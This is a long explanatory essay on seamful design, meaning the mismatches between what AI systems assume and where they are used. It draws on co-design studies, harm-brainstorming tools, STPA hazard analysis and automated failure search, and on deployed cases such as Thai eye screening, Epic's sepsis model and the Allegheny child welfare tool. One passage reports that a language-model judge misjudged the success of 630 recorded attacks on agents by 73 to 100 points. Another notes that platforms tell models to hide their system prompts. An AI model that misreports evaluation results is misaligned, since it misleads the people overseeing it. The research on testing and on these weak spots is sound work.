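Abstention also affects the person who has to take over. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI system that estimated the chance of each of three possible causes. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see every prediction and others to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system withheld its errors far more reliably than a real one could. They also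 hid a few correct predictions to make it less perfect.

| Decisions where the AI was wrong | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. An organisation that withholds predictions can't assume that people will decide as they would have without the system.

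### Who carries the burden

Seam notices also give users more work, and critics can fairly object that this suits the organisation. The bank saves the cost of a repair, while its officers spend a few minutes on every affected application. If Nadia overlooks the notice and accepts a wrong rejection, her manager can point out that she had a warning.

Saxena and colleagues describe similar burdens in other jobs. A lawyer who drafts a motion with ChatGPT has to verify every citation, which can use up the time the program saved. Users may also lack the authority to act on their doubts alone. In Allegheny County, a note about the 2014 change in the law might give a supervisor a reason to doubt a high score, but the supervisor would still have to use the override process. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that technical explanations can burden people who are neither able nor motivated to engage with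 them, and a badly chosen seam could do the same.

Proponents of seamful design argue that a team has to find the seams before it can repair them. One participant in their study called the results "a ready-made task list" for developers. Another compared the process to designing a car with a crumple zone, which doesn't prevent crashes but makes them less deadly. When a corrected model is awaiting a regulator's approval, people still using the old version are better off knowing what is wrong with it.

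Listing the seams does not repair them, though. Participants wanted to know how much each seam affected the system's decisions so that they could fix the worst ones first, but the procedure doesn't show this. A notice might even delay a repair by making the problem seem already dealt with.

In Ahmed's case, the advocates of prevention are right. The bank can describe the seam using information already on file, so software can apply the referral rule more reliably than a tired officer can. A notice would be better only if the bank couldn't change the software in time, perhaps because the vendor controlled it.

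Telling users about a mismatch is much more justified when only they know the deciding fact, such as how often the power fails at a clinic that uses the radiotherapy software. The developer could add a field for it, but someone at the clinic would still have to understand why it mattered and fill it in. The doctor also needs permission to depart from the software's plan, or the warning will only add to the pressure on the doctor.

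If errors are severe and users can neither spot them nor overrule the system, it is better to switch the system off until it is repaired than to rely on a notice. Where a notice is a reasonable stopgap, the organisation should name who is responsible for the repair and set a date for it, so that staff don't keep doing the extra checks indefinitely.

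## Whether mismatches can be found in advance

Someone has to notice a mismatch before anyone can write a notice about it or repair it. Ehsan and colleagues believe a team can find many seams in advance by working backwards from imagined failures, though they accept that no team will find them all. A sceptic could answer that people in a workshop mostly write down problems they have already met, and that the worst seams are those nobody in the room has thought of.

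Knowing what share of the serious seams a team finds, and what share of its list is false or trivial, would settle much of this disagreement. Suppose Loandao has 20 seams serious enough to cause wrong decisions, and the bank's team lists 15 seams, 10 of which are among the 20. The team has found half of the serious seams, and a third of its list is false or trivial. But calculating either figure requires knowing the 20 serious seams, and most of them would become apparent only after officers had used the program for a while. Researchers have mostly counted the seams and harms that people write down, which is much easier.

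### The co-design study

Ehsan and colleagues chose their 43 participants from 258 people who answered online advertisements, favouring those who described their work in detail. The group included product managers, designers, researchers, specialists in responsible AI, data scientists (four of whom worked on lending systems) and five loan officers. Only one knew anything about seamful design beforehand.

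The video sessions lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants watched an introduction to the story of Nadia and Ahmed, and the researchers worked through one example from start to finish. Each participant then chose a breakdown, wrote seams that could cause it and argued for the ones that should go on the Reflection Card. At the end, participants applied the idea to a project of their own and said what they thought of the process.

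Everyone wrote at least one seam. Together they wrote 85, about two each, and selected 47 to show to the loan officer. Thirty-five of those 47 belonged to the three stages after a system's release. The most common stage was people's use of the output, and the most common breakdown, chosen 17 times, was over-reliance on the AI and the loss of skill it may cause.

The exercise favored seams that arise after release, so the 35 don't show that most seams arise then. Half of the stages on the whiteboard covered that period, the story followed a loan officer at work, and the card had room only for things she could use. A flaw in the test data could be just as serious and still be left off the card.

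The examples probably influenced the results too. The researchers supplied four sample breakdowns, and their overview of the results also has four, which suggests that most people worked from the samples. One loan officer wrote that updating a model doesn't guarantee that it complies with policy, which is close to the sample seam about shifting practices and policies. The researchers also saw no obvious difference between job roles in the number or kind of seams. The shared examples may have steered everyone the same way, even though loan officers and data scientists know different things about lending. The study also had only five loan officers, so a real difference would have been easy to miss.

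Participants' own projects are better evidence that the idea travels. Besides the radiotherapy software, they described two other systems that had gone wrong:

- An airline's pricing algorithm misfired during the Covid-19 pandemic because its developers had built it on data from before the pandemic. The participant thought that travel agents who knew this would neither have trusted its prices blindly nor rejected them all.
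- A team working on international aid removed race and other protected categories from its data and assumed that the algorithm would therefore be fair. The algorithm used ZIP codes instead and discriminated on that basis.

In both cases the participants already knew what had gone wrong. The cases show that people can describe a past failure as a seam after less than an hour's practice, but whether anyone could have done so in time varies. The aid team could have, because postcodes are well known to be a possible stand-in for race. A developer who asked a South Asian clinic about its electricity would have learned about the power cuts. Nobody building a pricing model in 2018 could have put the pandemic on a card, though by the spring of 2020 anyone who knew the date of the training data could have done so within days. For seams like this one, how soon the team checks for mismatches again after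 release matters more than how imaginative it is beforehand.

The study leaves open whether mismatches can be found in advance. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have found as many seams with an ordinary checklist or a blank page. Nobody compared the 85 seams with a real lending system to see which were true or what was missing. No loan officer decided on an application while a working system displayed a card. Much of the evidence for the procedure is what participants told its designers. Ehsan and colleagues say readers should treat the findings as "formative rather than evaluative", and call for longer studies of how the process works in organisations and affects users.

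Someone could at least estimate how complete a list of seams is. Suppose two teams search the same system separately, one finds 20 seams, the other finds 15, and six appear on both lists. The first team has found six of the second team's 15, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all the seams, there are about 20 / 0.4 = 50, and the two teams together have found 29 of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would probably be too low, since both teams would notice the obvious seams and miss the obscure ones, but a bank could still see from it that its list was far from finished.

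### Wording and ranking the seams

Participants understood the idea of a seam fairly easily, but they struggled to write one that a loan officer could act on. For example, the warning about putting too much weight on credit scores would be more useful if it named a group, such as recent immigrants whose credit history in the country is too short to be informative. By the end, every participant had written something the researchers counted as a success.

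Ranking the seams is harder. A user-experience researcher wanted figures, such as one seam affecting 35 per cent of decisions and another 10 per cent, so that the team could deal with the bigger one first. Such a figure could be the share of decisions a seam touches or the share it makes wrong. For the outdated loan limit, the bank can easily count the decisions it touches, but needs manual reviews to estimate how many it makes wrong.

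For other seams, even the first number is hard to get. If the people who labelled the training data were biased, the bias could affect every decision slightly. To measure it, the bank would have to label the data again, retrain the model and see which decisions changed. Without such figures, a team that ranks seams by how many user goals they serve could rank a trivial seam that serves all three goals above a serious seam that serves only one.

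Participants feared rivalry between teams, which is also partly a problem of missing information. A product manager who wants to keep a seam off the card can argue that it rarely matters, and the ethics team has no figures to reply with.

Many participants wanted their organisation to keep a shared collection of seams, sorted by field, problem and stage. One suggested starting with the documents in which companies already record their systems' limitations. Teams with such a collection would not each have to rediscover the same problems, though they might be less likely to look for new ones.

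### How other methods compare

Several other tools help developers imagine harm, and researchers have compared some of them with alternatives. *RiskLens* (2026) describes AHA!, which generates examples of how a system's failures could affect different people; ExploreGen, which suggests possible uses and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act; and BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Another tool, Farsight, uses the prompt a developer has written for a language model to find reports of related incidents and suggest uses, affected people and harms.

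The experiment in *Farsight* (2024) includes the comparison that the seam study lacks. The researchers asked 42 people, recruited mainly at Google, to list the harms an email summariser might cause. Participants then examined a second system using one of three aids: Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined existing resources. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Compared with their first lists, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

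More harms could just mean more far-fetched ones, so seven raters with experience in responsible AI judged how likely and how severe the 989 harms were. The average ratings did not differ significantly between tools, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality. The disagreement is also a problem for anyone choosing seams, because the contents of a card may depend on who attended the meeting.

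Participants found it hardest to imagine how different people would use a system. One said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it". Another realised that an "American-centric" view had kept them from considering that a government might use the technology to monitor people's phones. Before using a tool, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them started by asking who would use the system and for what. This is a better way to find seams because it directs attention to where the system will be used.

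Knowing the place where a model is used also helps people find mismatches. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops in which 54 people considered either a chatbot companion or a program that allocates kidneys for transplant. Some teams could ask an AI tool for help.

| Risks listed | Without AI help | With AI help |
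|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 80 | 96 |
| Kidney allocation | 42 | 46 |

Five expert coders, who agreed with one another far more than Farsight's raters did, judged that AI help made the chatbot risks more plausible and more serious. They found no such general improvement in the kidney transplant risks, although those were somewhat more unusual. Most participants were educated and had experience with AI, and they had less to say about transplants with or without the tool. The AI's risks were mostly about what a model can and can't do, while the teams' own risks were more about society and the long term. There were only ten workshops, so differences between teams could explain part of this. Still, a bank that wants to find where its lending rules conflict with its software should probably invite more loan officers before it buys a better tool for suggesting risks.

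### Looking for gaps between the parts

Safety engineers have more experience with this problem. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) introduces two of their methods to machine learning. Failure mode and effects analysis works through a system part by part. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps how the parts of a system, including people, control one another, and looks for dangerous states that can arise even when every part works as intended. Loandao is an example, since its code ran correctly throughout.

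In 2020, a team using STPA could have drawn a diagram of the regulator, the bank, the model and the loan officer, and would have found no route for a new rule to get from the regulator to the model. The team could then have required someone to check Loandao against each new regulation, without having to guess that the loan limit would change or that the new limit would be five. This kind of analysis looks for connections that are missing from the first day, so it doesn't depend on predicting events.

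The evidence for STPA is encouraging but thin. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), which concerned safety-critical software without AI, found STPA 12 per cent more effective than failure mode and effects analysis, though it took people 22 minutes longer. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to Google, finding the defects they identified beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Seamful design needs this kind of evidence because it compares a team's list with real incidents. But it doesn't show how many other incidents the analysis would have missed, and a cause may be easier to see when people already know about the incident.

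The outcome also depends on where the team draws the system's boundary. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied both methods to image generators, warns that different boundaries can lead to drastically different results. STPA would not have helped the bank's team if they had left the regulator out of their diagram.

### What experts expect and what goes wrong

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with events on a much larger scale. It compared 869 incidents from a public database with both the risks that developers mention in model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the risks that researchers had collected from 43 published frameworks.

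| Share of each source's entries | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias (44 per cent) and technical limitations (37 per cent). These two categories made up about half of the incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. They wrote far less about what people might do with a model. Fraud is not usually a seam, but over-reliance can result from one, and developers hardly mentioned it. In the seam study, by contrast, over-reliance was the most popular breakdown. The researchers had drawn participants' attention to users' behaviour, which may be the most useful thing such a procedure can do.

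The incident column is an imperfect standard because the database draws on news reports, which cover scams that use fake videos to take people's savings but not a loan officer who slowly stops checking the software. The 2 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often over-reliance causes harm.

Rao and colleagues also cast doubt on whether developers' published documents about limitations are a useful source of seams. Of roughly 461,000 model cards, 14 per cent had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections contained no real information. Most of these uninformative sections still had the template's request for details. Companies' internal documents may well be more detailed.

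### Models without a fixed place of use

Loandao does one job in one bank, but a general-purpose language model such as the one behind ChatGPT may explain a blood test to someone in Manila and draft a contract for someone in Leeds. Nobody can list everything people will ask of it, and its makers had no particular place in mind, so it is hard even to say what its seams are. Outsiders also cannot compare the training data with their own circumstances, because companies disclose little about the data.

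A chatbot's instructions can also contain assumptions that users don't see. The company that offers the chatbot usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that take precedence over what the user types. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that companies generally don't publish these prompts and that most platforms tell the model to conceal them. If the prompt tells the model to assume that users live in the United States, someone in India could get the wrong legal advice and have no way to find out why.

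Ehsan and Riedl begin their argument about such models with a test. In February 2023, a school-age relative of Ehsan's asked whether ChatGPT could help with his homework by summarising papers and books. Ehsan asked it to summarise a paper he had written with Riedl. The summary was fluent, but ChatGPT had invented the authors' names and the publication details. It had also added a cultural dimension to the paper's framework, which had only social and technical ones, and Ehsan almost missed this error even though he had co-written the paper.

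Because users can't open up a commercial chatbot, and would gain little if they could, Ehsan and Riedl propose three ways to explain a system from outside:

- **Other people's experience.** A note beside an output records who accepted or rejected it, what they did, when and why.
- **Probing.** A program breaks the user's question into smaller ones that are easier to check. If the chatbot gets a paper's authors wrong, the student has a reason to doubt the rest of its summary.
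- **Seams.** The user learns where the designers' assumptions differ from real use.

The case against looking inside a model has weakened somewhat. Anyone with enough computing power can inspect a model whose developer publishes its weights, and non-specialists have used PatchLens to experiment with a small part of a model's internal state. Most people would still find little that they could act on. But the proposal by Ehsan and colleagues doesn't explain who would find the seams of a system that anyone can use for anything, and they concede that a team may be unable to foresee every breakdown of a large-scale model before release.

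The problem is easier to manage when an organisation adopts a general model for one purpose than when a person uses a chatbot at home, with no team to look for mismatches. If the bank used a chatbot to answer officers' questions about lending rules, it would know where the chatbot would be used and could run the procedure much as it did for Loandao. It could note, for example, that the chatbot may have learned the old loan limit. Many of these systems also pass information between separate components, such as a search tool and a language model. Ehsan and Riedl point out that people can inspect each component's inputs and outputs even if they can't interpret the model itself, so the bank could show officers which version of a regulation the chatbot had retrieved.

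### Searching for weak spots automatically

For general models, then, researchers have started to search for failures by machine. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, use one language model to write test questions for another. The program sometimes looks for new topics and sometimes writes variations on a question the model got wrong. To decide which earlier question to build on, it gives each candidate a score:

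score = p + β × √(ln N / n)

Here p is the share of follow-up questions that the model failed, n is the number of times the program has built on this candidate, N is the same count for its branch, and β sets how much extra weight less-explored candidates get. If β is 1 and N is 12, a candidate with 8 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30, while one with a single failure in 2 attempts scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. The program tries the second one next, despite its lower failure rate, because it has been tested much less.

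The program then groups similar failures and describes what each group has in common. For one DeepSeek model, failures on existing tests formed 4 groups, while those found by the search formed 10 smaller, more specific ones. For a small Llama model, the number of groups rose from 4 to 19. Each difficult question cost less than ten cents. Newer versions of models failed on narrower subjects, such as a particular effect in atomic physics. That is progress, but it makes the remaining weak spots harder for an ordinary user to guess.

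Huang and colleagues used only questions whose answers a program could verify. Their search can therefore find factual and calculation errors, but it would not reveal that a clinic's staff are too busy to read the answer, or that a correct answer about American law is useless in Kenya. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit. Its method looks for weaknesses among concepts that a separate tool has identified inside a model, so it can't detect a gap in any concept the tool doesn't represent.

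It can be hard to tell whether an agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, has failed. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped tasks by which of 18 models passed or failed them. The groups helped predict where another model would fail. Given one task that model would fail and one it would pass, the method ranked them correctly about 88 per cent of the time. Saban also examined 630 records of attacks on agents. When a language model judged whether the attacks had succeeded, the success rates it reported differed from the rates based on what the agents had actually done by 73 to 100 percentage points. A team that relied on such a judge would get a badly distorted list of weak spots.

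Users can report problems that no test covers. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of risks reported by users, has a separate category for mistakes in particular languages. But the people who least fit a designer's assumptions may also be the least likely to appear in such reports. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a list of harms from comments on Reddit, whose users tend to be young, male, American and highly educated. It warns that the list probably under-represents older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. A farmer who gets bad advice in Bengali may never post about it on an English-language forum, so finding few complaints about Bengali is not evidence that the model speaks it well.

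### Telling users about weak spots

Even without a complete list, a company could tell users more than "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 American adults. Of these, 116 saw only that standard warning. The other 384 first read cards that each described a risk and gave an example. In one, a person asks how to prepare for starting a family with "my partner", and the chatbot replies with advice for "you and your husband". Some participants read about risks of language models in general and others about risks specific to health. Half of the card designs also explained how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five conversations about health.

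The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no clear difference. But people who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the standard warning). Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among those who disliked thinking problems through.

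Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, since some people may have been too sure of themselves before. We can't tell from the study, because participants didn't have to decide whether a particular answer was right. They did apply the warnings selectively. The cards made them less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition or impairment, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship.

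The cards described types of error that any language model might make, so a reader could not learn from them which questions this model tends to get wrong, or in which languages. A notice with that information would be much closer to the one on Nadia's screen, and someone would have to test the model in those languages before writing it.

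## What failures in deployed systems show

Ehsan and colleagues invented Ahmed's bank, so they could say exactly which rule had changed and who knew about it. In a real clinic or county office, researchers have to work that out afterwards. Comparing these cases means asking what the system's makers assumed, what was true where people used it, who knew about the difference, and whether a notice, an explanation of the computation, better documentation or a repair would have helped. Field studies usually document the assumptions and the actual conditions well, but only partly establish who knew about the difference. They rarely compare responses, so judgments about what would have helped are mostly inference, except where a team changed something and reported the result.

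### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught in time. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, so nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found that nurses emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking pictures at a time and typically heard back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal, but not how severe the damage was.

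Google offered the clinics a deep-learning model that could assess a picture in under ten minutes and had detected signs of the disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces over eight months to observe and interview the nurses. A parallel study measured the model's performance on patients who had agreed to take part.

The designers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a certain standard. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Under the original protocol, a patient with a rejected picture had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse believed the eye was healthy. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

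Rejecting a doubtful picture is a form of abstention, and a reasonable precaution because a dark patch could hide disease. The designers seem to have given less thought to how a rejection would affect the patient. A second appointment is a small nuisance for someone who lives near a specialist, but someone who lives far away may lose a day's pay. A threshold that is sensible where specialists are nearby can therefore be too strict where they are not, even though the model behaves identically in both places.

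The system also needed an internet connection, because it sent every picture to the cloud for analysis. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours, or one every 12 minutes. If each patient needed two pictures, uploads took two to three of those 12 minutes, so they don't fully explain the queue. Internet outages and repeated photographs may account for some of the remaining time.

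*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. The model caught 91 per cent of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 85 per cent for the regional specialists who checked its work, and both correctly cleared just over 95 per cent of the others. But 31.5 per cent of patients were referred, for reasons that included ungradable pictures and poor eyesight as well as disease. A team that measured only accuracy would not know how many of those referrals were necessary.

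Google's engineers and the nurses each knew part of the mismatch. The engineers knew the quality threshold, while the nurses knew the lighting, the internet connection and, often, what they could see in the rejected picture. The nurses would have learned little from a notice that the model rejects dark pictures, because they would have found that out within days. They needed an alternative to referring the patient when the model rejected a picture.

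During the study, Google's team changed the protocol without changing the model. Instead of automatically referring every patient whose picture was rejected, they had eye specialists review the picture alongside the patient's medical records. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures.

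If an explanation had named the fault in a picture, such as too little light on one side, the nurse could have tried to fix it before the patient left the chair. Documentation would have been most useful before the first visit, because a health ministry that knew the threshold could have run some of each clinic's existing photographs through the filter and counted the rejections.

Such problems also occur in rich countries. MDedge reports an American study in which 42.5 per cent of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5 per cent from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. A developer who tested only in specialty clinics could have missed the higher rate in primary care in the same country.

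The Thai nurses had also hoped to use the model's results as evidence that their own readings were right. Several were frustrated that doctors dismissed those readings ("They don't believe us", one said). When the system rejected a picture, they had no result to show the doctor. Their hope resembles contestability, one of the goals of a seam notice, except that they wanted to contest the doctors' judgement rather than the model's output.

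### An alarm that followed the doctors

In the Thai clinics, local conditions caused problems for an accurate model. Epic's first sepsis model had a more basic problem, because the company and its critics disagreed about what counted as predicting sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

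Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. According to Epic's figures, the model would rank a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported 63 per cent for the Michigan stays.

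In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap between claimed and actual accuracy to two choices Epic made. The company identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although a warning is most valuable for patients whose sepsis they have missed.

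The first version also used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues name as a possible cause of its poor performance. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the patient's score. A test that includes this score will credit the model with finding a case, even though the score only reflects the doctor's own suspicion. When the Michigan researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, the model's performance fell.

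The model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18 per cent). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). The 843 it caught made up 12 per cent of its alarms, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly; doctors had treated the rest in time anyway.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Singh said the company's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Tests elsewhere gave widely different results, so a hospital could not assume it would match the best of them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a range from 47 per cent, slightly worse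 than chance, to 83 per cent, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic knew how it had defined sepsis, and doctors knew when they had ordered antibiotics. But unless doctors also knew that the model used those orders, they could not tell whether an alarm was an independent warning or just reflected their own decision to treat. An explanation of the computation might have worked better here than in the loan case. The first version of the model was a regression with fixed weights, so a program could have calculated each input's contribution much as it could for Loandao's simple sum. A doctor who saw "antibiotics ordered" among the main reasons for an alarm would have had good grounds to discount the alarm, because the only other fact she needed was when she had ordered them, which she already knew.

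That would have helped only when the alarm went off. The model missed twice as many patients with sepsis as it caught, and when it missed one, there was no alarm to explain. A standing notice could have reminded doctors that a low score doesn't rule out sepsis, but it wouldn't have shown them which patients to examine again. The hospital's managers were better placed to act. If the information sheet had given the definition of sepsis beside the accuracy figure, they could have compared that definition with the one regulators use to judge hospitals, and tested the model before relying on it.

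Epic's main response was to release a second, locally trained version in November 2022. Hospitals train it on the research definition of sepsis, as Dutta and colleagues describe. Wong and colleagues found that, before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, this version ranked 80 to 90 per cent of pairs correctly, one to three percentage points lower than without that restriction. Dutta and colleagues found a much larger drop with lactate tests in Massachusetts, which suggests that at some hospitals the scores may still partly reflect what clinicians already suspect.

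The second version is also limited by how quickly a hospital can draw and analyse blood, which varies partly with its workflows and patient numbers. Epic recommends excluding scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because they are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory in Georgia and 30.1 per cent at the University of Michigan.

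The alarm is less useful than its reported sensitivity suggests, because that figure leaves out some sepsis patients. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they included. At Michigan they included 69.9 per cent of cases, so if the excluded patients got no usable warning, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases. The same calculation gives about 54 per cent at Emory.

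Unlike the outdated loan limit, a missing blood count is something the hospital's software can detect for each patient. It could display a message such as "No reliable sepsis score yet: waiting for blood count" until the result arrives. A nurse could then hurry the test along or watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues did not test such a message. Its wording would matter, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more treatments when the AI withheld a wrong prediction than when they had no AI.

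Doctors who already get too many alarms might ignore one more message. At the thresholds in the study, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeats would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

A repair also helps only the hospitals that install it. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Doctors using the first version would benefit most from knowing that an antibiotic order can raise the score.

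### What the call screeners knew

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates its score from administrative records, while the screeners who answer the county's child welfare hotline also hear the caller's account. The tool's makers counted on screeners to combine the score with that account, but this is difficult for screeners who don't know which facts the score already includes.

The county's own description leaves this unclear. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the program analyses "hundreds of data elements for each person" involved in an allegation, which a screener could easily take to mean almost everything about that person.

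For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors at the county's office. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation that used the tool, and two supervisors make 14 decisions. The tool had been in use for five years, but many workers still found it a source of tension. How much they relied on it depended on what they knew about the family beyond the model's data, what they believed the model could do, and the pressure they felt from the organisation to follow it.

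Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) report in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that the screeners interviewed felt unsure which information the model had, and wanted the interface to help them understand how it fitted with their other sources. They were asking for something close to a seam notice, which users rarely do in field studies. For example, the notice could be as short as "This score uses county records only and does not include what the caller has told you". It would remain true after most updates and apply to every call.

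A screener who doesn't know what the score includes can make two opposite mistakes. If she wrongly thinks it includes the caller's account, she may give that account too little weight. If she doesn't realize it already includes an old police record, she may count the record twice. A list of the model's inputs would help prevent both mistakes, so documentation could provide much of the benefit of a seamful explanation if screeners could open it during a call.

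Workers also questioned the relevance of facts the model did have. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one who thought that a prison term ten years earlier was irrelevant to the family's current situation. Feature attribution could help here by showing how much the prison term had raised the score, but a notice about missing facts would not.

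Kawakami and colleagues found another mismatch in the tool's purpose. It predicts the risk of removal from home, which workers knew was not quite what they had to judge. Screeners have to decide whether someone should investigate a report, which also depends on what the caller saw and whether another investigation took place recently. Retraining the model on more records would not fix this mismatch, because the model would still predict removal.

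The county would not necessarily have done better without the tool. GroupLens found that workers' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm alone would have produced. Rittenhouse, in a study accepted in 2026, found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening and removals from home. The results are compatible because the first study compares workers using the tool with the algorithm alone, and the second compares them with workers who had no tool.

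### Wrong scores without a warning

The same office provided an unusual test of how people handle errors they haven't been told about. When the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a fault in its database queries caused some facts about families to reach the model as zero, so a parent with a history of child welfare cases could appear to have none. This was a programming error rather than a seam, but it gave workers some scores that were too low or too high.

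In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with those workers had seen. They examined 11,802 reports up to December 2017 for which a worker had seen a score and been free to decide. The displayed score ran from 1 to 20. If any child's score for risk of removal reached 18, the system labelled an investigation mandatory, though the supervisor could override this.

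Workers investigated different shares of families at the same displayed score, depending on what the correct score was, so they were not simply following the display.

| What the worker saw | What the corrected score showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | The risk was higher | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The score was right or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" investigation | All such cases, right or wrong | 66% |
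| "Mandatory" investigation | The label was wrong | 57% |

When families should have had the mandatory label, workers also investigated them at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were less consistent about inflated scores, and outside the highest range, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no clear sign that workers corrected for them.

The corrected score is itself a prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The outcomes of investigations give the corrected score some support. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose risk had been understated, compared with 15 per cent of the others. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families that were not investigated. The 57 per cent is not an error rate either,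 because some of those callers may have given good reasons to investigate.

Workers probably did this without realising that the tool was faulty. They could still read the correct history in the family's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, although a retrospective study can't separate their effects. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

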